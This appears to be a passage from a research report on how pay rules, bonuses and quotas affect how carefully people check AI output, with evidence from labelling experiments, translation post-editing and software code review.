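Participants accepted the AI's answer without trying the image themselves in 50.5 percent of cases. Much of this was sensible, since they accepted 73 percent of suggestions on images where the AI does better and only 22 percent on images where people do better. Only the 22 percent suggests overreliance. The experiment does not show how much of the acceptance came from the pay, because no group earned an hourly wage or worked without a time limit.

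### Bonuses for working without the AI

The other two groups tested a remedy, a bonus b for a correct answer worked out independently. The bonus exactly cancels the advantage of accepting the AI's answer when b = c / *h*, which is 1.25 pence for the person in the example. A larger bonus makes people work alone even when the AI is more likely to be right.

One group earned 3 pence for each correct label and another 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. At those rates, the person in the example should never accept a suggestion, even one certain to be right, because accepting earns 3 pence and working alone earns 3.8 pence on average after the cost of effort. The last group also earned 3 pence per correct label, but got a 6 pence bonus for independent work only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn from labelling was £1.80 in all three groups.

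| Pay per correct label | Accepted the AI's answer | Images finished | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy where people beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 25.4 | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for any independent answer | 13.0% | 26.9 | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for independent answers on low-confidence images | 19.9% | 23.6 | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus led participants to label more images themselves, but accuracy fell slightly. Participants often chose to work alone and then entered the answer the AI had just given them. Independent answers matched the AI's at a rate of 45 percent in this group, compared with 17 percent in the group without a bonus. Some of that increase would have happened even without copying, because people who label more images themselves will agree with the AI more often. But several participants wrote that they had chosen to "solve" images where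 they already agreed with the AI, because it paid more. Copying is also quick, which may be why this group finished the most images.

When the bonus applied only to certain images, participants accepted 10 percent of suggestions on those images and 45 percent on the rest. Their accuracy rose only on the images with a bonus, so the bonus seems to have shifted effort to those images rather than made people more careful in general. Participants also reported a heavier mental load, which accounted for about a quarter of the drop in the number of images they finished.

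Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of what an employer would get from five minutes of work. Participants on the plain 6 pence produced about 16 correct labels and 9 wrong ones, those on the flat bonus about 17 and 10, and those on the targeted bonus about 15 and 8. An employer who counts only correct labels would pick the flat bonus, despite the gaming. The targeted bonus is better if a wrong label does more harm than a correct one does good.

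The differences in accuracy are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Those tests give more weight to participants with more precise results, and their p-values are below 0.001. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations, and by 0.25 on the images where people do better. With 60 people per group, an ordinary comparison of averages needs a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop in how often people accepted the AI's answer was 1.3 to 1.6 standard deviations, well above that threshold. The evidence that pay changes how often people accept an AI's answer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the finished work.

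### Larger rewards for being right

A simpler way to discourage careless acceptance is to pay more for correct answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with 114 people who had to find the right exit from difficult mazes. An AI system suggested an exit, sometimes the wrong one. Each participant did half the mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and the other half for 50 cents, in random order. People followed wrong suggestions less often at 50 cents.

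Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, which made it easier to notice when the route went through a wall. In the researchers' statistical model, the highlighting reduced overreliance more than two and a half times as much as the fiftyfold increase in pay. In a small companion experiment, the route turned blue wherever it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

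The number of mazes was fixed, so participants could not earn more by completing extra ones. The experiment varied the loss from a wrong answer, which was either 1 cent or 50 cents. In the terms of the checking model, it raised exposure without changing the reward for volume.

Two later experiments used tasks closer to office work and found little or no benefit from a bonus. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten figures, all labelled as coming from an AI system, but the researchers had written them and put errors in some. Everyone earned £1.95. A random half also learned, just before starting, that the most accurate 10 percent would receive another 75 pence.

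The bonus offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the share of errors people missed. The sample was large enough that a substantial effect would have been hard to overlook. But the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence per participant on average, for about nine minutes' work on the tables. Beck and colleagues suggest it may have been too small, or that people may have doubted they could reach the top 10 percent. They also think many participants were already doing their best.

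The bonus in Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Complementarity*, was much larger. The team at Google DeepMind hired people by the hour through Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. Raters could search the web, and some also saw material from an AI fact-checker. The researchers offered people in some groups a bonus equal to the hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80 percent of them right.

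Jain and colleagues compared raters' accuracy with and without the bonus on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker's confidence in its verdict was lowest. Raters who had no AI help were right 67.3 percent of the time without the bonus and 68.9 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time without the bonus and 72.4 percent with it. The bonus made raters spend longer on each sentence but did not clearly improve their average accuracy.

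The only sign that the bonus helped came from sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged wrongly, which were also harder for people. On these, the bonus raised the accuracy of unassisted raters from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, a difference that only just passes the usual significance threshold. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did worse on these sentences than raters with no AI help, even when the bonus could double their pay. The groups with both AI help and a bonus worked a week later than the others, so small differences between them and the other groups are weak evidence.

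The 80 percent rule may also have rewarded slow work, since someone who rated fewer sentences would have a better chance of the bonus without being any more accurate. A rater who is right two-thirds of the time has about a 35 percent chance of reaching 80 percent over six ratings, but only about an 11 percent chance over fourteen, which is roughly an hour's work at the average pace in these experiments. Jain and colleagues don't report whether raters noticed this.

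### When a correction takes extra work

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to report an error. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in. This second group marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more of the seeded errors.

Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for people who only had to mark the error, and a statistical model controlling for age, attitudes and time spent found no difference. The extra work also discouraged people from rejecting correct figures. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the document. In a brief for investors, missing a wrong figure may do far more harm than flagging a correct one for a second look.

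This is the closest thing to a volume incentive that Beck and colleagues tested. The fee was the same however many corrections a person made, so each correction took time and added nothing to their pay. The same is true for an analyst paid per brief who spots a doubtful figure, because finding the right one means going back to the filing. The analyst may save time by deciding that the figure is probably fine. In the models in the previous section, finding errors is the step that takes effort, and workers correct whatever they find. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that people can report fewer errors when corrections are awkward to make, even when the errors are in front of them.

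### Better AI, same pay

People may also check less because they expect to find fewer errors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, varying the quality of the AI system while keeping the pay rule the same. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's actual score. Some recruiters had no AI help. The others received recommendations from a system that was perfect, right about 85 percent of the time or right about 75 percent of the time, and they knew which kind they had.

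Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the 85 percent system spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent system, followed the recommendation more readily, and made less accurate assessments. His model explains this by assuming that a person can become certain of the right answer by making an effort. The more reliable the AI's signal, the more often the person decides that the effort isn't worthwhile, and the signal's remaining errors then go uncorrected.

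The difference in accuracy is much smaller than the title suggests. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, an essay on the experiment, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker system and 74.4 percent with the better one. The statistically significant difference was in a score that also counted recruiters' confidence, and it only narrowly passed the threshold. Collins also points out that the two systems were described differently. The better one was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some", so recruiters may have been reacting to the words. He is more optimistic that the effects on time and effort would hold up in a repeat of the experiment.

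His main objection matters more for volume incentives. If a quota had forced recruiters to accept every recommendation from the better system, they would have been right 85 percent of the time instead of 74. They spent time overruling it, and that made their results worse. Pressure to finish more work does harm only when it displaces checking that would have improved the draft, and on this task checking mostly would not have.

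Beck and colleagues found no such reaction to apparent quality. They gave some participants three correct figures at the start and others three wrong ones, and both groups performed about the same on the remaining seven. Three figures are little evidence about an AI system, though, whereas the people who hired Dell'Acqua's recruiters told them the AI's accuracy rate.

### Halving a quota

None of these experiments set a quota. The best recent evidence on quotas comes from the Chinese medical-device company described in the first section, but the monthly quota it cut from 200 to 100 was for queries to an AI assistant, not finished work.

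The comparison relies on branches having adopted the lower target at different times. Headquarters announced it in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation while others told their staff at once. Of the 42 branches that Gong and colleagues studied, 19 switched in July 2025 and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. The branches were not assigned at random, but those that switched had looked similar to the others beforehand, and their query counts had followed similar trends.

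Most of the queries that disappeared under the lower target were repeats or off-task. The estimated loss of useful queries, about three a month per employee, is too imprecise to interpret, because the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 6. Use seems to have improved. Each employee sent about 11 more queries a month with the highest possible score for relevance to their work, and the share of queries that were repeats or off-task fell from 31 to 18 percent.

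Employees still aimed for the target after it fell from 200 queries to 100. Exactly 100 queries were sent by 11 percent of active users, about the same share as had previously stopped at exactly 200. But a quarter now sent more than 110, while only 5 percent had sent more than 220 under the old target. More people now found it useful to go beyond the target. Among employees who had never been close to 200, total use hardly changed, but useful queries replaced wasteful ones.

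Even employees who had tried the assistant before it was compulsory cut back on repeats and off-task queries when the target fell, so the padding had not come only from people who disliked the tool. The original quota may still have led more staff to try the assistant, because the share who had ever used it rose from 15 to 46 percent in the quota's first month. But every branch started at the same time, so Gong and colleagues can't separate the effect of the quota from whatever else changed that month.

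The 7 percent rise in sales was measured among more than 500 salespeople in eight branches. Gong and colleagues cannot say whether it came from the time saved or from better use of the assistant. Either way, these employees had a good use for the time. The fine for missing the target was about 2 percent of average monthly pay and 7 percent of average performance pay, which implies that more than a quarter of the average employee's pay depended on performance. Someone whose quota for finished briefs falls from 40 to 30 a week would also gain time, but might have no such financial reason to spend it on checking.

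### Why the results differ

The size of the reward explains some of the disagreement. In the maze experiment, a correct answer became worth fifty times as much. Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus tripled the pay for some images, from 3 to 9 pence, for about twelve seconds' work on each. Beck and colleagues offered an average of less than a penny per figure for close to a minute's work, which was unlikely to change much.

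Jain and colleagues' bonus doubled people's pay and visibly slowed them down, so its size cannot explain their result. A better explanation is that extra effort did not reliably help people find the errors. Anyone can trace a route through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall, but judging a sentence about chemistry or history requires finding a trustworthy source and knowing how to read it. In a later round, without AI help or a bonus, raters from the same pool scored 74.1 percent on the difficult sentences, compared with 67.3 percent before. Jain and colleagues attribute this improvement, about four times the difference that the bonus made, to practice.

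Beck and colleagues' results show the same limit within a single task. Participants correctly handled 82 percent of figures with garbled digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31 percent of those where spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. One figure, from the technology company BlackBerry, was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it. Participants who don't know the rule can still get the answer wrong even if they spend more time checking the table.

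A piece rate should lead workers to miss more of the errors that a few extra minutes would have caught, such as a figure copied from the wrong column. It should have less effect on errors they would not have recognised anyway. An employer who tests a new pay rule on drafts full of subtle errors could therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that pay doesn't affect errors.

Attitudes to AI may also matter more than a modest bonus. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants who viewed AI and automation favourably missed more errors than sceptical ones, and attitude predicted performance better than age or sex did. The researchers measured participants' existing attitudes a week earlier, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

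Workers' beliefs about whether anyone will check their work are harder to compare, because every experiment that paid for accuracy also scored the answers. Participants in the maze and photograph experiments knew that each wrong answer would cost them money. In most workplaces an error is far less likely to be traced, as in the clock factories where a bonus for quantity raised the defect rate. The employees with the query quota could see only their monthly count, and nobody at headquarters looked at what they had written before changing the target. They submitted a large volume of repeated and irrelevant queries, a much less restrained response than any in the experiments that scored each answer. This fits the idea that people cut corners where they expect nobody to look, but the jobs and rewards also differed, and none of these researchers varied the chance of being caught.

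Online participants have less to lose in other ways, because they have no client or professional reputation at stake and a wrong label on a blurry photograph harms nobody. Doctors or translators might check more carefully for the same money. But they might also have far more to gain from hurrying, since the volume incentive applies to their whole income and not to a few pence over five minutes.

### Pay by the item against pay by the hour

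None of these experiments directly tested volume pay, which would require giving people the same AI drafts, randomly assigning them to earn by the item or by the hour, and counting the escaped errors. Holstein and colleagues paid everyone for each correct item, and Jain and colleagues paid everyone by the hour. Comparing the two studies wouldn't isolate the effect of pay, because labelling photographs and checking facts are such different tasks.

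Few other studies of AI-assisted decisions have examined the question. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies from 2023 or earlier in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Just over half mentioned a bonus, usually for accuracy. Only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Few had varied the pay on purpose, and their results differed. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to how much people trusted a model.

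Kaur and colleagues also found that researchers usually pay participants a flat amount and rarely explain how they chose it. Finishing a £1.95 study in ten minutes instead of fifteen raises a participant's hourly pay from £7.80 to £11.70 and lets them start the next study sooner. An experiment may therefore include a volume incentive even when none is apparent, and some of the errors that researchers studying overreliance attribute to misplaced trust in AI may come from participants hurrying to finish.

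## Translation: lower rates per word for correcting machine output

Translators earned piece rates long before machine translation was good enough to use, usually a fixed amount per word of the original text. Many now earn less per word for *post-editing*, which means correcting a machine translation. In a typical job, a translation agency runs a client's text through a translation system and sends the result to a freelancer, who corrects it against the original. Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026) notes that industry reports have ranked post-editing as the fastest-growing service since at least the 2010s.

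Buyers of translations have trouble judging them. A company that orders a Czech version of its website may have nobody who reads Czech, and a viewer puzzled by a subtitle doesn't know who corrected it. Better systems have also made the remaining errors less obvious. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reports experts' warnings that the more natural a machine translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter.

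### Paying by the word, by the change or by the hour

Most agencies pay a discounted word rate for post-editing. Some pay according to how much of the machine translation the translator changed. Software compares the draft with the final version and calculates the words the translator inserted, deleted, replaced or moved as a percentage of the text. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) applies a published price scale of this kind. The translator earns 35 percent of the full translation rate for changing less than 10 percent of the text, and 40 percent for changing between 10 and 20 percent. Agencies can also pay by the hour.

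The table compares hourly earnings on a 1,000-word text. It assumes a full translation rate of 10 cents a word, and the working speeds are invented. A quick reader goes through the translation in 30 minutes and looks at the original only when something seems wrong. A careful reader spends an hour comparing every sentence with the original and another 15 minutes correcting 110 words.

| How the agency pays | Quick read, few changes | Careful comparison, few changes | Careful comparison, 110 words changed |
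|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents a word | €120 an hour | €60 an hour | €48 an hour |
| By the amount changed | €70 an hour | €35 an hour | €32 an hour |
| €40 an hour | €40 an hour | €40 an hour | €40 an hour |

Both the word rate and the rate based on changes pay twice as much per hour for quick reading as for comparing every sentence. Under the rate based on changes, a translator who compares every sentence and finds nothing wrong earns €35, the same as one who would not have noticed an error. This rate is meant to compensate translators for bad drafts, but here the 110 corrections add only €5, so a translator who wants to earn more would do better to start the next text than to look for more errors.

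Translators near a threshold can earn more by making needless changes. One who has changed 95 words out of 1,000 can replace another five with synonyms in about a minute and earn €5 more. Further from the threshold, a few extra changes earn nothing, even if the text needs them. The count also doesn't reflect how important each change is. Correcting a wrong dose may change only one number and so count for less than rewriting a clumsy sentence about the weather, which may change fifteen words.

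Savoldi and colleagues' own experiment shows that such a scale can leave much of the extra work unpaid. They asked 88 people to correct Google Translate output so that the people mentioned in each sentence were either all women or all men. The system tends to use masculine forms, so the feminine versions needed more correction. When professionals corrected Italian translations, the feminine versions took 78 percent more editing time and more than twice as many changes. The price scale would have paid only 14 percent more for them, €203 compared with €177 for an average sample of about 5,600 words. A flat word rate would have paid €177 for either version. Savoldi and colleagues warn that poor compensation could lead translators to make fewer changes than a text needs, but they did not test this by varying pay.

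Their measure of editing time counts unchanged sentences as zero. This suits a study of correction effort, but it leaves out the time translators spend reading those sentences and deciding they are right.

An hourly rate pays translators for all the time they spend on a text. Girletti and Lefer's *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025) covered 176 freelance translators in Belgium in mid-2024. The translators overwhelmingly preferred hourly rates for post-editing, but agencies mostly imposed word rates. *Lost in compensation* (2025), by the same researchers, reports on a focus group of eight British language companies. The companies considered hourly and change-based rates the least useful, though they recognised that word rates cause problems for freelancers.

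The companies have some reason to avoid hourly pay. An agency has to quote the client a price before anyone knows how long the work will take, and it can't see how a freelancer at home spends the hour. Some translators object too, because an hourly rate pays a fast, experienced translator less for the same text. An agency could limit the hours it pays for, but that would bring back the pressure to hurry. Savoldi and colleagues took about 25 words a minute as the industry's standard speed for post-editing. A limit based on that speed would allow 40 minutes for 1,000 words, so the careful reader in the table, who needs 60, would work 20 minutes unpaid.

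### What agencies pay

Belgian agencies paid an average of about 10 cents a word for translation and about 6 cents, roughly 40 percent less, for post-editing. They paid even less, around 3 cents, for revision (checking another person's translation), so low pay for checking is not new. The average translation rate had hardly changed since 2018, so its purchasing power had fallen, and freelancers whose work shifted from translation to post-editing also moved to a lower rate. Only 21 percent of respondents were satisfied with agency pay for post-editing, the lowest figure in Girletti and Lefer's survey.

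Some cuts have been much larger. In the Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English to Czech, says a big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, says agencies in her field cut their word rates by about half.

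A subtitler who used to translate six minutes of video an hour would have earned $30 at the old rate of $5 a minute. Earning $30 at $1.50 a minute takes 20 minutes of video an hour, which leaves three minutes to watch and correct each minute of it. Post-editing is often faster than translating from scratch, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily reduce hourly earnings. To earn the same per hour, a translator must handle 67 percent more words after a 40 percent cut and twice as many after a 50 percent cut. After Čermoch's 70 percent cut, a subtitler must handle more than three times as much video.

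Translators interviewed by the newspaper doubt they can work that much faster without lowering their standards. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, says checking a machine translation properly means studying both texts at once, which he finds two or three times harder than translating. Another translator described having to "churn out text as quickly as possible" to maintain her hourly earnings while still trying not to let any errors through. She faces the same pressure as the worker with an income target in the earlier illustration. These interviews are evidence of pressure and stress, but they don't show how many errors got through.

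Surveys give conflicting results on how widely rates have fallen. In 2024, for the first time, most freelancers in the European Language Industry Survey reported lower prices, and in 2025, 23 percent were considering leaving the profession. In another 2024 survey of about 600 people, which Girletti and Lefer also cite, rates had risen or stayed the same for around 70 percent. Girletti and Lefer's own respondents in Belgium and Switzerland were mostly dissatisfied with how low their rates were, not with the method of payment. Hourly pay may therefore not solve the problem, because a very low hourly rate would still pressure translators to take on more work than they can do well.

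*Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a 2024 survey of 381 ITI members. Those who did more post-editing considered their pay less fair and felt they had less control over their work. They also enjoyed post-editing more, and the amount they did was unrelated to whether they planned to stay in the profession. The survey can't show that post-editing caused the dissatisfaction, since translators with fewer other clients may accept more of it.

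### When faster work lowers the rate

The agency Translated defends lower word rates as a way to share the benefit of better drafts. In its example, a translator called Hanna handles 600 words an hour and earns €24, or 4 cents a word. If better drafts let her handle 900 words an hour, the agency pays her about 3.3 cents a word and she earns €30 an hour.

This works if Hanna can do 900 words an hour with the same care. If better drafts need fewer corrections but take just as long to compare with the original, she may manage only 700 words and earn about €23. If she stays at 600, she earns €20. She can avoid the loss by comparing fewer sentences with the original.

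The agency Translated bases the rate on the average time that translators spend per word, which it considers the most reliable measure of machine translation quality. But this time also falls when translators check less. If a lower rate makes them hurry, the agency may conclude that its drafts have improved and cut the rate again. Workers on piece rates have long worried that employers will respond to faster work by lowering the rate, a response economists call the ratchet effect. Whether it happens at Translated would depend on whether the agency also counts errors left in the finished work.

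### How many errors survive

The most direct count comes from Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*. They used three commercial systems to translate research abstracts about language technology from English into French. Sixteen experts in that field corrected some of the drafts, and so did a group of four drawn from translators, linguists, and translation students and teachers. For the 24 abstracts that both groups corrected, the researchers recorded what happened to every machine error.

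| | Language group (4 people) | Subject experts (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine translation | 358 | 353 |
| Corrected | 194 | 255 |
| Changed but still wrong | 33 | 30 |
| Left untouched | 131 | 68 |
| New errors introduced | 26 | 33 |
| Errors in the final text | 190 | 131 |

The language group left 37 percent of the machine errors untouched, compared with 19 percent for the subject experts. Most of these errors were not serious, and the count includes awkward phrasing and other small faults. All the critical errors in the corrected texts were in one abstract, corrected by one member of the language group. That group had only four people, so the comparison is weak evidence about translators in general. The experts also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers encouraged them to correct abstracts of their own papers.

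Pay did not vary in this study, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups. Minder and colleagues suggest two reasons. People trained in translation often learn to change only what is necessary when they post-edit, and the language group may not have known the field well enough to recognise a wrong term. The language group's final texts contained an average of 2.6 terminology errors each, compared with 1.6 for the experts. Translators who don't know a term can look it up, but those paid by the word aren't paid for that time. Low pay and a lack of specialist knowledge could leave the same errors uncorrected.

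The counts also give a reason to worry about paying people for changes. The subject experts changed 132 passages that were already correct and introduced errors in 33 of them (25%). The language group changed 75 correct passages and introduced errors in 26 (35%). Nobody had a financial reason to make these changes. A translator adding changes to reach a higher pay band would probably choose safe ones, such as swapping synonyms, but even a synonym can be the wrong technical term.

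DeepL's drafts scored highest before correction, but after correction they averaged 84.5 points out of 100, compared with 89.7 for Systran's. People may have been less careful when the draft looked good, as the recruiters with the better AI system seem to have been. But each system translated so few abstracts that the difference could be due to chance.

### Thirteen errors planted in the text

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested whether highlighting suspicious words helps professionals correct machine translations. Of the 42 professional translators in the study, 24 did the main editing, half into Italian and half into Dutch. The others supplied earlier corrections or judged the quality of the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, and the researchers planted 13 critical errors in them, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing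 "not".

Six of the 24 professional editors saw no highlights and corrected 44 percent of the planted errors. The other 18 saw highlights from one of three sources: changes that earlier translators had agreed on, a model trained to detect errors, or the translation system's uncertainty about its wording. These three groups corrected between 60 and 63 percent.

Some errors were much harder to catch than others. All six editors without highlights dealt with a passage added to one translation, and five corrected a title that the researchers had translated too literally. Only one noticed a pair of swapped numbers, and all six missed three of the four wrong acronyms. A wrong acronym or number can look normal in the translation, so an editor usually has to compare it with the original to find it, and a word rate gives editors least reason to take that step. The pattern isn't perfect, since four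 of the six corrected a verb whose meaning had been reversed.

The highlights based on the system's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but the editors who saw them corrected only 60 percent of those errors. These highlights also covered 16 to 20 percent of the text, and most of the highlighted text was fine. Several participants called highlights distracting or too inaccurate to rely on, and most said highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The counts suggest that highlights did help, but with six people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

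Highlights could also lower the hourly earnings of a translator paid by the word. Two-thirds of the editors who used highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, in some cases taking twice as long, though two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. A medical translator paid by the word would therefore have a reason to switch off a tool that helps catch serious errors, unless the agency paid for the extra time.

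Translators with the same instructions changed very different amounts of text. Without highlights, the Italian translators changed 5 percent of the text and the Dutch translators 14 percent, although the drafts were of similar quality. With highlights, the Italian translators changed more than twice as much, while the Dutch translators changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part, but with three people per language in each group, individual habits could matter just as much. Either way, an agency that pays by the amount changed would be paying partly for the translator's editing style.

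### Fast editors and hurried editors

Sarti and colleagues also compared fast and slow editors and found no clear relationship between speed and how much the text improved. On its face, this suggests that paying by the word, which rewards speed, need not lead to more errors.

However, the comparison is between different people. Editors who were fast in a trial round mostly stayed fast throughout the study, with or without highlights, which suggests that speed was a lasting trait. Some translators type faster, know the subject better or settle on a wording sooner. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if an agency cut the rate and a naturally slow editor tried to work at a fast editor's pace. None of the studies described here varied deadlines or pay to test this.

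The quality scores may also have understated the harm. Raters scored a sample of sentences out of 100, and the scores differed little between highlighted and unhighlighted work, even though the counts of planted errors differed. A reversed number in a long abstract could be the only error that matters to a doctor reading it, but it barely changes an average score.

A word rate also affects who takes the work, as piece rates did at Safelite. A single low rate attracts people whose skill lets them work quickly, but also people who are willing to check less. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they now refuse post-editing, and that people with less skill and experience are taking their place. If so, the share of errors left in the finished text could rise even if no individual translator changes how they work.

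In Savoldi and colleagues' experiment, high-school students had twice as much time as the professionals for the same kind of task, but worked faster and changed less. They corrected the gendered words, which the instructions emphasised, and mostly ignored the accuracy of the rest. Beginners in paid post-editing have more training than these students, but extra time alone won't help them find errors they aren't looking for.

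### When a rough translation is enough

Agencies can fairly argue that careful checking is not worth its price for every text. Companies often use unedited machine translation for low-value, short-lived material, post-editing for moderately important material, and human translators for texts where an error could be serious. Many post-editing jobs also require only *light* post-editing, in which the translator makes essential corrections and leaves clumsy but understandable sentences alone.

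The checking model supports this reasoning. If an error in a hotel review wastes a total of only 60 minutes of readers' time, instead of the 600 in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile only until the escape rate falls to 10 percent, instead of 0.85 percent.

A high price per word would also leave most text untranslated. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander. Almost none of that text would otherwise have reached a human translator. Paying Belgian post-editors 6 cents a word to check it all would cost €60 billion a month, about twice the translation industry's estimated annual revenue, which Sakamoto and colleagues put at $31.7 billion.

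This argument is much weaker for contracts and medical texts, and the lower rates apply to more than hotel reviews. The translator whose agencies halved their rates works on legal and financial documents. A low rate also reduces checking where errors can do harm. At the same 6 cents a word, a translator can compare an easy text carefully with the original but has to hurry through a difficult one, because it takes longer to check. An agency that wants more care on risky documents would have to pay more for them or allow more time.

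It would also have to persuade the client that the extra care is worth paying for. The Financial Times reports that more companies are now dropping post-editing and using the raw machine translation. In Minder and colleagues' study, that would have left about 350 errors in the abstracts. The language group left 190, having missed more than a third of the machine errors and added some of its own.

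## Software: counting code while colleagues do the checking

A colleague usually reads a programmer's code before anyone uses it, so an error has to get past two people, whereas a translator who hurries through an AI draft may be the last person to compare it with the original. The second check makes software safer in principle, but it also lets one person earn credit for producing code while another does the checking.

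A programmer who wants to alter a program submits the new lines as a proposed *change*. On GitHub, the website where many companies and volunteer projects keep their code, this is called a pull request. Automated tests run the altered program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A colleague reads the change and either asks for corrections or approves it. After approval, someone merges it into the shared code, from which the company builds the version its customers use. If it causes trouble later, the programmers can *revert* it, which restores the earlier code.

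Tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A test may confirm that a 10 percent discount comes off the price correctly, but there may be no test for a customer who enters two discount codes at once. A careful reviewer might think of that case, but many reviews were short even before AI tools spread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which most reviews involved few people, little discussion and a quick approval.

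### What managers count

Programmers are rarely paid per change. Most earn a salary, and their bonuses and promotions depend on performance reviews, so any incentive to produce more comes from what managers count. Since 2025, several large companies have started counting AI use. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in an April 2025 memo that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use (quoted in Willison, 2025). Teams also had to show that AI couldn't do a job before hiring someone for it, according to *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs* (Nolan, 2025). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who had not adopted AI tools, as He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

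Meta's head of personnel told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. An employee built a ranking of about 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens (the fragments of text that AI systems process) they used. Fortune (2026) reported that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 24 million a day per person. The employee took the ranking down after its figures became public, and Meta told Fortune that it had not asked the employee to do so.

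Amazon assured its staff that their AI use would not affect performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching anyway. Some employees gave AI systems useless tasks to climb Amazon's ranking, which the company then dropped. In July, Fortune reported that a senior vice-president had told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* quotes a Microsoft engineer who inflated their AI use to avoid appearing near the bottom of the company's dashboards.

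Supporters of these rankings argue that many programmers distrust AI tools and don't use them long enough to learn what they can do. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) reports that about 30 percent of developers trust AI output little or not at all. Conaway writes for DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build and release software.

 They may need a push to find out where the tools help.

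These rankings measure AI use rather than finished work, so they affect errors indirectly. Employees who have to show heavy AI use have a reason to generate unneeded code, which a colleague then has to read. Staff at the Chinese medical-device company who had a quota of AI queries also padded their totals, but nobody had to read the extra queries.

*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 1,000 developers in five countries. In the survey, 47 percent said their employers judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 52 percent said they used it more than necessary to meet expectations. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the survey comes from Adaptavist, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. By contrast, the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its staff on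 AI but gives them no credit for the time it saves, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026).

A target for output itself is easier to connect with errors. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized business-software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged changes per engineer per month. In a study that doesn't name the company, He and colleagues obtained its records from before and after the email.

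### Who gets the credit and who does the checking

A count of merged changes credits the author but not the colleague who reviews them, even though reviewing takes time the colleague could have spent writing code. On most teams the same people write and review, so the count rewards them for writing and approving changes quickly.

If both the author and the reviewer miss an error, the harm falls on users, or on maintainers who may have to work out years later why the code behaves as it does. GitHub records who wrote and who approved each change, so tracing an error is far easier than it was in the clock factories. But many software companies avoid blaming individuals for failures because they want people to report them, so an author who is easy to identify can still face few consequences.

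AI widens the difference between the author's effort and the reviewer's. A person who writes 300 lines by hand has to think about each of them, and a reviewer can usually tell from the code how well the author understood the problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) argues that reviewers can no longer tell this from AI-written code alone. The author may have spent an hour on it or may not have read it, and the reviewer has to decide how closely to check it before knowing which.

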